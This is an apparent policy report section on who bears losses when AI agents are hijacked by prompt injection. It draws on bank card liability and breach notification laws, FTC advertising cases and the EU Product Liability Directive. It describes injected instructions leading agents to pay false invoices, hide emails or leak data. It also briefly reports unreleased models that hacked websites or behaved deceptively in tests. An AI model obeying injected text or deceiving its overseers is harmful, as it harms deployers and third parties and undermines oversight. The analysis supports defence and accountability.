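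Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Similar laws in California and New York centre on the safety frameworks that developers publish, so the Illinois auditors will probably spend more time checking whether a developer follows its framework than whether its agent obeys a malicious web page. Both the Accord and the Illinois law focus on companies that develop the most advanced models, so a company such as HubSpot, which builds agents on other companies' models, would face neither audit.

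## Making the informed party pay: bank cards and data breach notices

Tests, grades and certificates help only buyers who can find and interpret them. Another approach is to make the party that controls security pay when security fails, so that customers do not have to judge how good it is. American banks had to refund disputed cash withdrawals, and American shops with old card terminals had to pay for some frauds. Firms that lost personal data had to tell the people affected. The first two rules changed how banks and shops behaved, and the third probably reduced identity theft a little. The rules worked best where people could see the losses, contracts could pass them on, and one party could prevent them. Losses from a hijacked agent only partly meet these conditions.

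### Disputed withdrawals in America and Britain

When a bank statement shows a cash-machine withdrawal that the customer denies making, only the bank can inspect the system. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* describes how an American court dealt with this in Judd v Citibank. Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals, and Citibank insisted she must have made them. The judge ruled that Citibank could not treat its systems as infallible, because this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. American banks then had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud.

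In the early 1990s, British banks maintained that nobody could withdraw money without the customer's own card and PIN. When customers complained, the banks told them they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a friend or relative. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes a clerk in Hastings who issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe the customer, and discovered the thief only because he confessed.

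Denying every complaint also made fraud easier. Staff knew they could steal with little risk, and banks without central records of complaints could not see patterns in them. In June 1992, a government minister said that errors affected at most two withdrawals in three million. The admitted figure rose to one in 34,000, about 44 times as high, under pressure from a lawsuit.

Banks responded differently to two similar frauds. In New York, a dismissed technician watched customers type their PINs, copied account numbers from discarded receipts and stole over $80,000. His former bank sent a large number of security staff to the area and caught him. Thieves in England used the same method several years later. The bank that lost the most did not stop printing full account numbers on receipts until mid-1992, after Anderson had demonstrated the fraud on television.

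In America, false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted that automatic refunds would cause a huge number of them.

American banks also spent less on security than British ones, although they bore more of the losses. British banks bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the hardware mainly so they could cite it when fighting customers' claims. This resembles Grigg's account of companies that buy security products to avoid blame. Anderson's later history of the field, *Security Economics* (2012), credits the economist Hal Varian with explaining the puzzle as moral hazard, meaning that British banks took less care because the law protected them from the losses. According to Anderson, American banks spent their money more effectively and suffered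 much less fraud.

Anderson drew on court cases and on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, and he was advising hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. His cases are good evidence that those banks were careless, but weaker evidence of how much of the difference in fraud came from the refund rule, since American and British banks differed in other ways too.

### Who paid before and after October 2015

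The American refund rule protected customers but did not settle how banks and shops would split the cost of fraud. When someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that had issued the original card generally paid. Criminals could copy a card's magnetic stripe, but a chip generates a new code for every purchase, so a copied code is useless. Shops needed new terminals to read chips and had little reason to buy them while banks covered the losses.

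Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, explains that card networks such as Visa and Mastercard announced a change in 2011 and 2012. From 1 October 2015, the loss would fall on a shop that could not read the chip on a customer's card:

| | Shop has a chip terminal | Shop has an old terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Card has a chip** | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| **Card has only a stripe** | Bank pays | Bank pays |

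Petrol stations had until October 2020. The networks made the change through their own rules, without a new law. They collected the money through chargebacks, which take a disputed payment back from the shop. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the change.

Suppose a shop takes $2 million a year in card payments, counterfeit cards account for $9 of every $10,000, and new terminals cost $3,000. The fraud comes to $1,800 a year. Before the change, the bank would have paid it, so the shop would have gained nothing by upgrading. If all its customers have chip cards, the shop now pays the $1,800 itself unless it upgrades, so it would recover the cost of the terminals in 20 months.

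Shops upgraded quickly. Visa (2019) reported that the number of locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million, or 80% of American storefronts, in June 2019. The new rule was probably a major cause, since it gave shops a direct financial reason to upgrade, though banks were also issuing many more chip cards.

### Where the fraud went

Visa also reported that counterfeit card losses fell by 62% across all merchants between the third quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2019, and by 87% at merchants that had fully upgraded. Visa had promoted the change, but the larger fall at upgraded merchants is what one would expect if the chips worked.

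For debit cards, the improvement did not last. Hayashi estimates that counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from $9.00 per $10,000 spent in person in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but was back up to $9.10 in 2021. Visa's figures stop in 2019 and include credit cards, so they may be consistent with Hayashi's estimates. The rate on networks that traditionally require a PIN fell from $3.20 in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021. In Australia and France, the rate was about 10 cents.

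This is partly because American cards kept their magnetic stripes. A criminal could copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal might then read the stripe instead. Most American chip cards also worked without a PIN, so a stolen card remained easy to use.

Criminals could also buy things online, where a chip offers no protection. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) estimates that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Remote fraud, which is mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by $400 million in the first full year of the new rule.

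Online shopping was growing anyway, so the rule alone may not explain the rise in online fraud. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, finds that the rate of remote debit fraud on the Visa-type networks rose from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before the rule could have had much effect. It rose by less than $2 over the next two years. Online fraud surged in many other countries after they adopted chips, but Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because fraud in shops remained fairly easy.

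The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* gives broader figures on who bears the losses from debit and prepaid card fraud at large banks.

| Share of fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Banks | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% |

Total losses more than doubled over this period, from $7.80 to about $17.60 per $10,000 spent. Banks' losses hardly changed, at about $5 per $10,000, while merchants' losses rose from about $3 to almost $9. Much of that increase came from the growth of online shopping, where merchants already bore most of the losses, rather than from the chip rule.

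Cardholders' losses rose from about 14 cents to $3.84 per $10,000, even though the law still protects them. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days is liable for at most $50, and one who reports it later is liable for up to $500. Liability can become unlimited if the customer fails to report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of receiving the statement. Hayashi found no change in these protections between 2011 and 2021, and suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds or customers slower to report fraud. If banks became stricter, the legal limits no longer reflect who actually bears the losses.

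### Laws that make firms report breaches

When a thief steals a company's customer records, the customers may never learn how the thief got their details. In one American survey, 56% of identity theft victims did not know the cause. Breach notification laws require the company to tell them that it has lost their data. California adopted the first such law, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. The company has to pay for the notices and admit the failure in public, but these laws do not make it pay for the resulting thefts.

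Data breach notices could reduce identity theft in two ways. Customers who receive one can cancel cards or block new credit in their name, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices. Only the second way protects customers without requiring them to do anything.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. It uses complaints that victims in all 50 states made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009, grouped by state and half-year to give 800 observations. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the paper compares the change in complaints after a state adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had none. Its model also controls for lasting differences between states, national trends, unemployment, income and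 other kinds of fraud.

The comparison would mislead if states had adopted the laws because identity theft was already rising there. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted them sooner. Chance also played a part. Joe Simitian, who co-sponsored California's law, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

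The estimate is still uncertain. A draft of the paper put the effect at 5.7%, and an early version that Romanosky and colleagues presented in 2008, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The complaints also cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. The researchers show that their model can still measure how many thefts the laws prevented if the laws affected only thefts from breaches. But this argument applies only to the number of thefts, not to the percentage. If breaches caused 300 of 1,000 thefts, a 6.1% fall in thefts from breaches would prevent about 18, while a 6.1% fall in all thefts would prevent 61.

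The true effect may also be larger than the estimate. People who receive a notice may check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. A company has to follow the law of the state where each customer lives, so a national chain with customers in California may have improved its security everywhere. That would have reduced thefts in states without a law too.

Some breach notification laws may have worked much better than the average. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a later article's objection to treating the laws alike, since they differ in who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before a company has to send notices. The maximum penalty also differed and was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida.

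### Share prices and security spending

The evidence that embarrassment hurts companies is mixed. Among the studies that Romanosky and colleagues review, one found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect was short-lived. Another found a significant fall only when someone had gained unauthorised access to confidential information. In a third, breached companies performed worse overall in the following year than companies without a breach, but their sales grew more, which suggests that few customers left.

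The cost of sending notices may be a more dependable incentive. Anderson points out that writing to 5 million customers is expensive enough to interest insurers. At $1 a letter, it would cost $5 million even if the share price recovered the next day.

Romanosky and colleagues also cite a 2007 study suggesting that companies were investing more in security after the laws took effect. But higher spending is weak evidence of better security, since British banks had spent more than American ones and protected their customers less. The evidence is even weaker when a company may be spending to protect itself from blame.

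### Why the rules worked as far as they did

Customers could see card fraud because a bank statement lists every payment and its amount. Data breaches were harder to see, and notification laws solved only part of the problem. A notice tells customers that their data was taken, but it seldom allows anyone to trace a later theft to a particular company. This helps explain why the laws made companies pay for sending notices but not for the thefts that followed.

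Card networks could also move losses cheaply because banks and shops had already agreed to their rules, so a bank did not have to prove in court that a shop had been negligent. Customers' claims against banks need a similarly cheap procedure. The Complex Systems podcast episode *The magic spell that makes banks give you your money back* reports that banks handle over 100 million complaints a year under the American refund rule. It also reports that banks are now trying to avoid this duty for fraud on the payment service Zelle.

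Finally, the party that paid could do something about the fraud. A shop could buy a chip terminal, and anyone could check whether it had. But a party that can prevent fraud may still choose not to. Online merchants in America generally bear the cost of fraud, and they can pass it to the bank by using 3D Secure, which asks customers to confirm their identity, but Hayashi notes that relatively few have adopted it. Some may prefer paying for occasional fraud to losing customers who dislike the extra step. An agent vendor might likewise choose to compensate a few victims rather than make its product less convenient for everyone.

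### Losses from a hijacked agent

When an attacker tricks an agent into paying a false invoice, the loss is much like card fraud, with an exact amount that appears on a statement. But a liability rule, like insurance, would miss attacks that go unnoticed, such as one that hides an urgent email, because nobody would file a claim.

The cause of an obvious loss may still be unclear. A deployer would have to show that an injected instruction, not an employee's mistake, caused the payment. When the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the best records of what the agent read and did, which puts the deployer in much the same position as Dorothy Judd. A rule like the one that followed her case would make the vendor pay unless it could show another cause. That would encourage vendors to keep good records, which a rule like the British one would discourage.

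Contracts already connect the model's developer, the agent's vendor and the deployer, but no organisation sets common terms for all of them as the card networks did for banks and shops. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply the models for nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, so they may have enough bargaining power to impose such terms. But they would be deciding their own share of the losses. Contracts also don't help an outsider whose data the agent leaks, such as someone who sent the deployer an email.

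Shared control is a harder problem. The developer trains the model to resist attacks, the vendor supplies the tools and checks, and the deployer decides which files and accounts the agent can use. When an attack succeeds, each can plausibly blame the others. The chip rule avoided a similar argument because liability depended only on whether the shop had installed a chip reader.

A comparable rule for agents could depend on structural controls. Suppose a hijacked agent sends $20,000 to a criminal. The vendor would bear the loss if it had offered no way to limit payments. The deployer would bear it if it had raised the vendor's $1,000 limit to $50,000. The rule would also have to cover the case where the vendor set the limit, the deployer kept it, and the criminal still took $1,000. With chip cards, the bank bears the loss when both parties have met their obligations.

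No such rule could cover the model's own resistance to injection, because there is no equivalent of a chip terminal that developers could install and others could check. Making developers pay for every successful injection would still compensate victims and encourage developers to improve their models, but it could not ensure that a fix existed. Attackers might also move to whatever the rule left out, as card criminals could turn to magnetic stripes, stolen cards and online shops. If an agent's payments were strictly limited but its access to files was not, stealing files would become more attractive by comparison.

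Breach notices would also miss attacks that nobody notices. They tend to embarrass the company that held the data, which may have had no control over the model. If a notice had to name the agent involved, the vendor would share the embarrassment and other buyers would learn something about its product. The number of reported attacks would probably rise at first even if agents were becoming safer, as reported data breaches did when firms first had to disclose them.

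## Liability for agents: advertising law, product liability and contracts

When an attacker hijacks an AI agent, general law and the contract between vendor and deployer determine who pays, and no card network sets rules for it. The deployer usually bears most of the loss. American advertising law can stop a vendor from repeating claims it cannot support, but it does little to compensate customers who believed them. A new EU directive lets individuals claim compensation from software makers for some kinds of harm, but businesses cannot claim under it. For everything else, the deployer depends on a contract that the vendor usually wrote.

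### Evidence must come before the claim

The FTC enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) said that a company needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. It reasoned that such a claim implies the company has evidence, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. A company that publishes a claim without a reasonable basis therefore breaks the law even if the claim is true, although the FTC often sees no point in bringing a case once later evidence has shown this.

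The rule applies whether Akerlof or Grigg is right about what sellers know. A vendor breaks it by advertising a weak agent as robust, or by advertising any agent as robust without having tested it properly. Ignorance is no defence, so vendors have a reason to find out how good their products are before they advertise them.

A company that says "tests prove" something must have at least the evidence it describes. If an advertisement implies no particular kind of evidence, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by weighing the costs and benefits of getting it.

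### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons. More than 800 American schools had them when the FTC took action in November 2024. According to the complaint, Evolv had claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. Filters for prompt injection, such as PIGuard, involve the same trade-off between catching attacks and letting ordinary work through, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

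The second charge concerned test results that Evolv had advertised as coming from a "fully independent" third party. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the tester to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at the tester's conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of the report. Evolv released a 25-page version in which its scanner did fairly well. The 52-page version, which was released by mistake in response to a records request, showed that the scanner had detected only 58% of knives.

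Evolv disagreed with the allegations and settled without admitting any of them. It said the FTC had objected to its past marketing and had not challenged the core efficacy of its products. The second charge is still a useful warning to any agent vendor that commissions a test, because calling a tester independent is itself a claim that needs to be true.

### What Evolv's customers received

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Evolv from making claims about its products' performance, or about the results of any test, without competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order also let some schools cancel the rest of their contracts. Evolv paid no fine and refunded no past fees.

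The FTC had limited power to demand money because the US Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the legal provision later used against Evolv allows only orders that stop present or future violations. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, supported the right to cancel but thought it was at the very edge of the agency's authority. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the case but not the right to cancel.

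The right to cancel covered schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded those that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or added more scanners over 45 days after first using them. The FTC apparently thought these customers had been able to judge the product for themselves. A school would certainly notice false alarms during a month's trial, but it could find out that the scanners missed knives only if someone tried to bring one in. A company that tries an AI agent for a month has the same problem, because it sees every legitimate email the agent wrongly blocks but may not see a successful injection.

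Evolv (2025) reported that only five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled, accounting for 24 scanners and about $445,000 in annual revenue. Evolv presented this as a sign of satisfaction, and four customers did buy more scanners, but the low cancellation rate is weak evidence that the scanners work. Schools that cancelled would have needed a replacement. Grigg's point about avoiding blame also applies, since an administrator who removed the scanners would have had to explain that decision after any later attack.

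### Workado's 98.3% accuracy

The case against Workado is closer to a dispute about an attack success rate, because it concerned a single percentage. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or tested the underlying model. Norwegian students had trained it on summaries of academic research for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado took its figure from their test on academic text.

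Workado's customers mostly wrote marketing copy. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of AI-written texts. Agent vendors can make a similar mistake by quoting the system card of the model inside their product.

The two lower figures also show how accuracy can make a detector look better than it is. If both came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts to reach 74.5% overall. The effect can be much larger for prompt injection because most emails are harmless. If one email in 100 contains an injection, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

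The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 allows Workado to make claims about its detectors only if it has evidence sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness". Workado must have that evidence each time it repeats a claim. It must also keep its test data and any results that contradict its advertising, which would help the FTC investigate a later claim.

Customers may not see any of this evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order does not include that duty. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish on its website how well its tools work. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. The order should make Workado's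 future figures more reliable, but buyers still cannot check them.

### "Blocks 99% of prompt injections"

Suppose a vendor makes this claim about an email agent after running 1,000 attacks from a static set, of which 10 succeeded. The sample is large enough, since the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8% if the attacks were independent. But a customer would reasonably take the claim to cover attacks by real criminals, who can revise an email that fails. The FTC holds advertisers to reasonable interpretations of their claims, including what those claims imply.

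Its six factors for judging the evidence mostly favour requiring an adaptive test:

| Factor | How it applies to the 99% claim |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | An exact figure that customers cannot check |
| Product | An agent that reads private email and can send messages |
| Consequences if false | Customers may give the agent access they would otherwise refuse |
| Benefits if true | Buyers could choose safer agents, so the standard should not be impossibly high |
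| Cost of evidence | Low for a static test, much higher for an adaptive one |
| What experts consider reasonable | Security researchers recommend adaptive attacks |

The vendor's best argument is that evidence is expensive, especially for a small company. But a vendor that cannot afford an adaptive test can still make a narrower claim, such as that the July version of its agent blocked 990 of 1,000 published attacks and that nobody tested attacks revised to beat it. The test supports that claim, and a buyer would learn more from it than from the 99% figure alone. If the vendor changed the model in October, the Workado order suggests that it should repeat the test before making the claim again.

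It is uncertain how the FTC would rule on such a case. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing. A certificate such as AIUC-1 might help the vendor but probably would not settle the case, because under the 1984 policy, approval from an industry's own regulatory body does not automatically protect an advertiser.

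A claim to stop every attack would be far harder to support. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mick McNeil, the head of the agent vendor Deliverance AI, as saying, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." McNeil has a commercial reason to say this, because his product relies partly on limiting what agents can access, but the large developers have made similar admissions.

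The rule that advertisers must substantiate their claims applies only to objective claims, so a vendor can call its agent "built for the enterprise" with little or no evidence. A vendor that publishes no safety results, like most of those in the AI Agent Index, has nothing to substantiate. Stricter enforcement would make published figures more trustworthy, but it might also lead some vendors to stop publishing them.

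### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News, whose *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation began in the summer.

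On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, also reports that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before any lawsuit, and they do not mean that it has found a violation. The incidents behind them mostly involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, which is a different problem from prompt injection. But an agency with a company's internal safety records can compare them with its marketing, which customers cannot do. Separately, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

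### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, including software used over the internet, so it covers commercial AI agents. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless.

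A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, such as those in the Cyber Resilience Act once they apply. They must also consider how the maker presented the product. A vendor that advertises zero successful attacks, even accurately, may therefore raise the level of safety that its customers are entitled to expect, while one that warns them clearly about prompt injection may lower it.

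Victims of a hijacked agent would normally struggle to prove a defect, because the vendor holds the records. Under the directive, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, and it must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity still makes the case too hard to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The vendor can try to rebut either presumption.

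A vendor cannot reduce what it owes a victim by blaming the criminal who exploited the defect, or by excluding liability in its terms of service. It can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for prompt injection in general, which is well known in the industry, but a vendor might try it for a new form of attack.

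The main limit is that only natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| What the hijacked agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Alters a patient's records, which leads to an injury | Yes |
| Deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, unless a free backup exists |
| Sends someone's savings to a criminal | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
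| Leaks someone's private messages | Not for the leak itself, though data protection law may help |
| Deletes a company's files or pays a false invoice | No |

Most of the losses that worry companies buying agents fall in the last row. The directive may still help these companies indirectly, because a vendor that makes its agent safer for individuals will often make it safer for businesses too. But a vendor that sells only to businesses, for office work that rarely injures anyone, faces little risk of liability under it.

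Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a software update that substantially changes a product can make it count as new. A vendor that replaces the model inside an agent may therefore bring the agent under the directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law to match it where they can.

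### What contracts leave with the buyer

A company whose agent pays a false invoice must therefore rely on its contract to recover the loss. Standard terms for business software commonly supply the product "as is", exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and cap the vendor's remaining liability at about a year's fees. Vendors often promise to cover certain claims by third parties against the customer (an indemnity), but these are usually claims about copyright or patents.

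Suppose a deployer pays $60,000 a year for an agent, and an attacker uses it to steal records, which costs the deployer $2 million. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the vendor would owe at most 3% of the loss. It might owe nothing, because the deployer would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise. A robustness figure on the vendor's website may not count as a promise, because under many contracts the written terms are the entire agreement.

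A large customer, such as a bank, can negotiate. It could ask for a higher cap on the vendor's liability for losses from attacks, or for the right to cancel if the agent fails a repeat of the advertised test. A promise about a structural control, such as "the agent cannot send data to an address outside this list", would be easier to check, and so to enforce, than one about the model's resistance to prompt injection. The customer would also learn something if the vendor refused to make such a promise. A small firm that accepts the vendor's terms online gets no such promise and doesn't find out whether the vendor would refuse to make it.

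Contracts can also restrict what customers tell one another about a product. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using a clause that told customers not to publish reviews or test results without its consent. The court found the wording deceptive, but it did not rule that all such bans were unlawful. Buyers of agents should look for these clauses before signing, because they could prevent a customer from sharing the results of a good adaptive test it paid for.

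### Should vendors pay whether or not they were careless?

Under strict liability, a vendor pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The EU directive comes close to this for individuals, though it still requires the product to be defective. Extending strict liability to cover harm to businesses would greatly help buyers who cannot judge a product's quality, because they would no longer need to judge it.

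The earlier lemons market example shows why. A robust agent cost 80 to supply and was worth 100 to a buyer, while a weak one cost 30 and was worth 40. Suppose both do work worth 110, but attacks cost the buyer an average of 10 with the robust agent and 70 with the weak one. If vendors have to repay these losses, the robust agent costs them 90 in total and the weak one 100. Vendors would then supply robust agents, even though buyers still could not tell the two kinds apart.

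Strict liability leads vendors to supply robust agents only if they repay most of the losses. If they repay a share s, the robust agent costs the vendor 80 + 10s and the weak one costs 30 + 70s, so the robust agent is cheaper only when s is more than about 83%. In this example, vendors would go back to supplying weak agents if a fifth of the losses went unpaid because nobody noticed them or a contract capped liability. Other numbers would give a different threshold, but attacks that leave no trace weaken strict liability in any market.

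Opponents argue that deployers choose an agent's permissions and would become careless if the vendor always paid. Courts could reduce compensation for a deployer that had, for example, switched off a payment limit. The EU directive lets them do this when a victim is partly at fault. This is fair when the deployer ignored a specific setting, but much less fair when the vendor gave only general advice. Microsoft tells customers to review what Copilot produces, and if courts treated that as a duty, customers would bear nearly every loss.

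Another objection is that attackers adapt, so even a careful vendor will sometimes have to pay for attacks that nobody knows how to prevent. In those cases, liability looks more like a tax than an incentive. But it can still influence which tools vendors include and how quickly they respond to a new attack. If vendors pass on the cost, the higher price would also discourage customers from using agents for the most dangerous jobs. That price is hard to set because one new attack could hit every agent that runs the same model. Insurers find agents hard to cover for the same reason.

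Small vendors might leave the market, or stay and take too many risks. A startup with $2 million in assets can lose no more than that, so a 1% chance of a $50 million claim costs it $20,000 on average instead of $500,000. It has too little reason to be careful, and its victims would recover at most 4% of their losses. Compulsory insurance would fix this if insurers could price the risk, but high premiums might drive out careful startups along with reckless ones. Making the developer of the underlying model share the liability would protect victims better, since the developer is usually much richer, but it would then want control over how startups use its model.

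These objections are strongest against making vendors pay for every successful injection. They are much weaker when a structural control fails to do what the vendor said it would, as happened with the Copilot sandbox that was supposed to block outgoing traffic. In that case, the customer had not loosened any permission, the vendor had described the control in writing, and engineers know how to build and test such a block.
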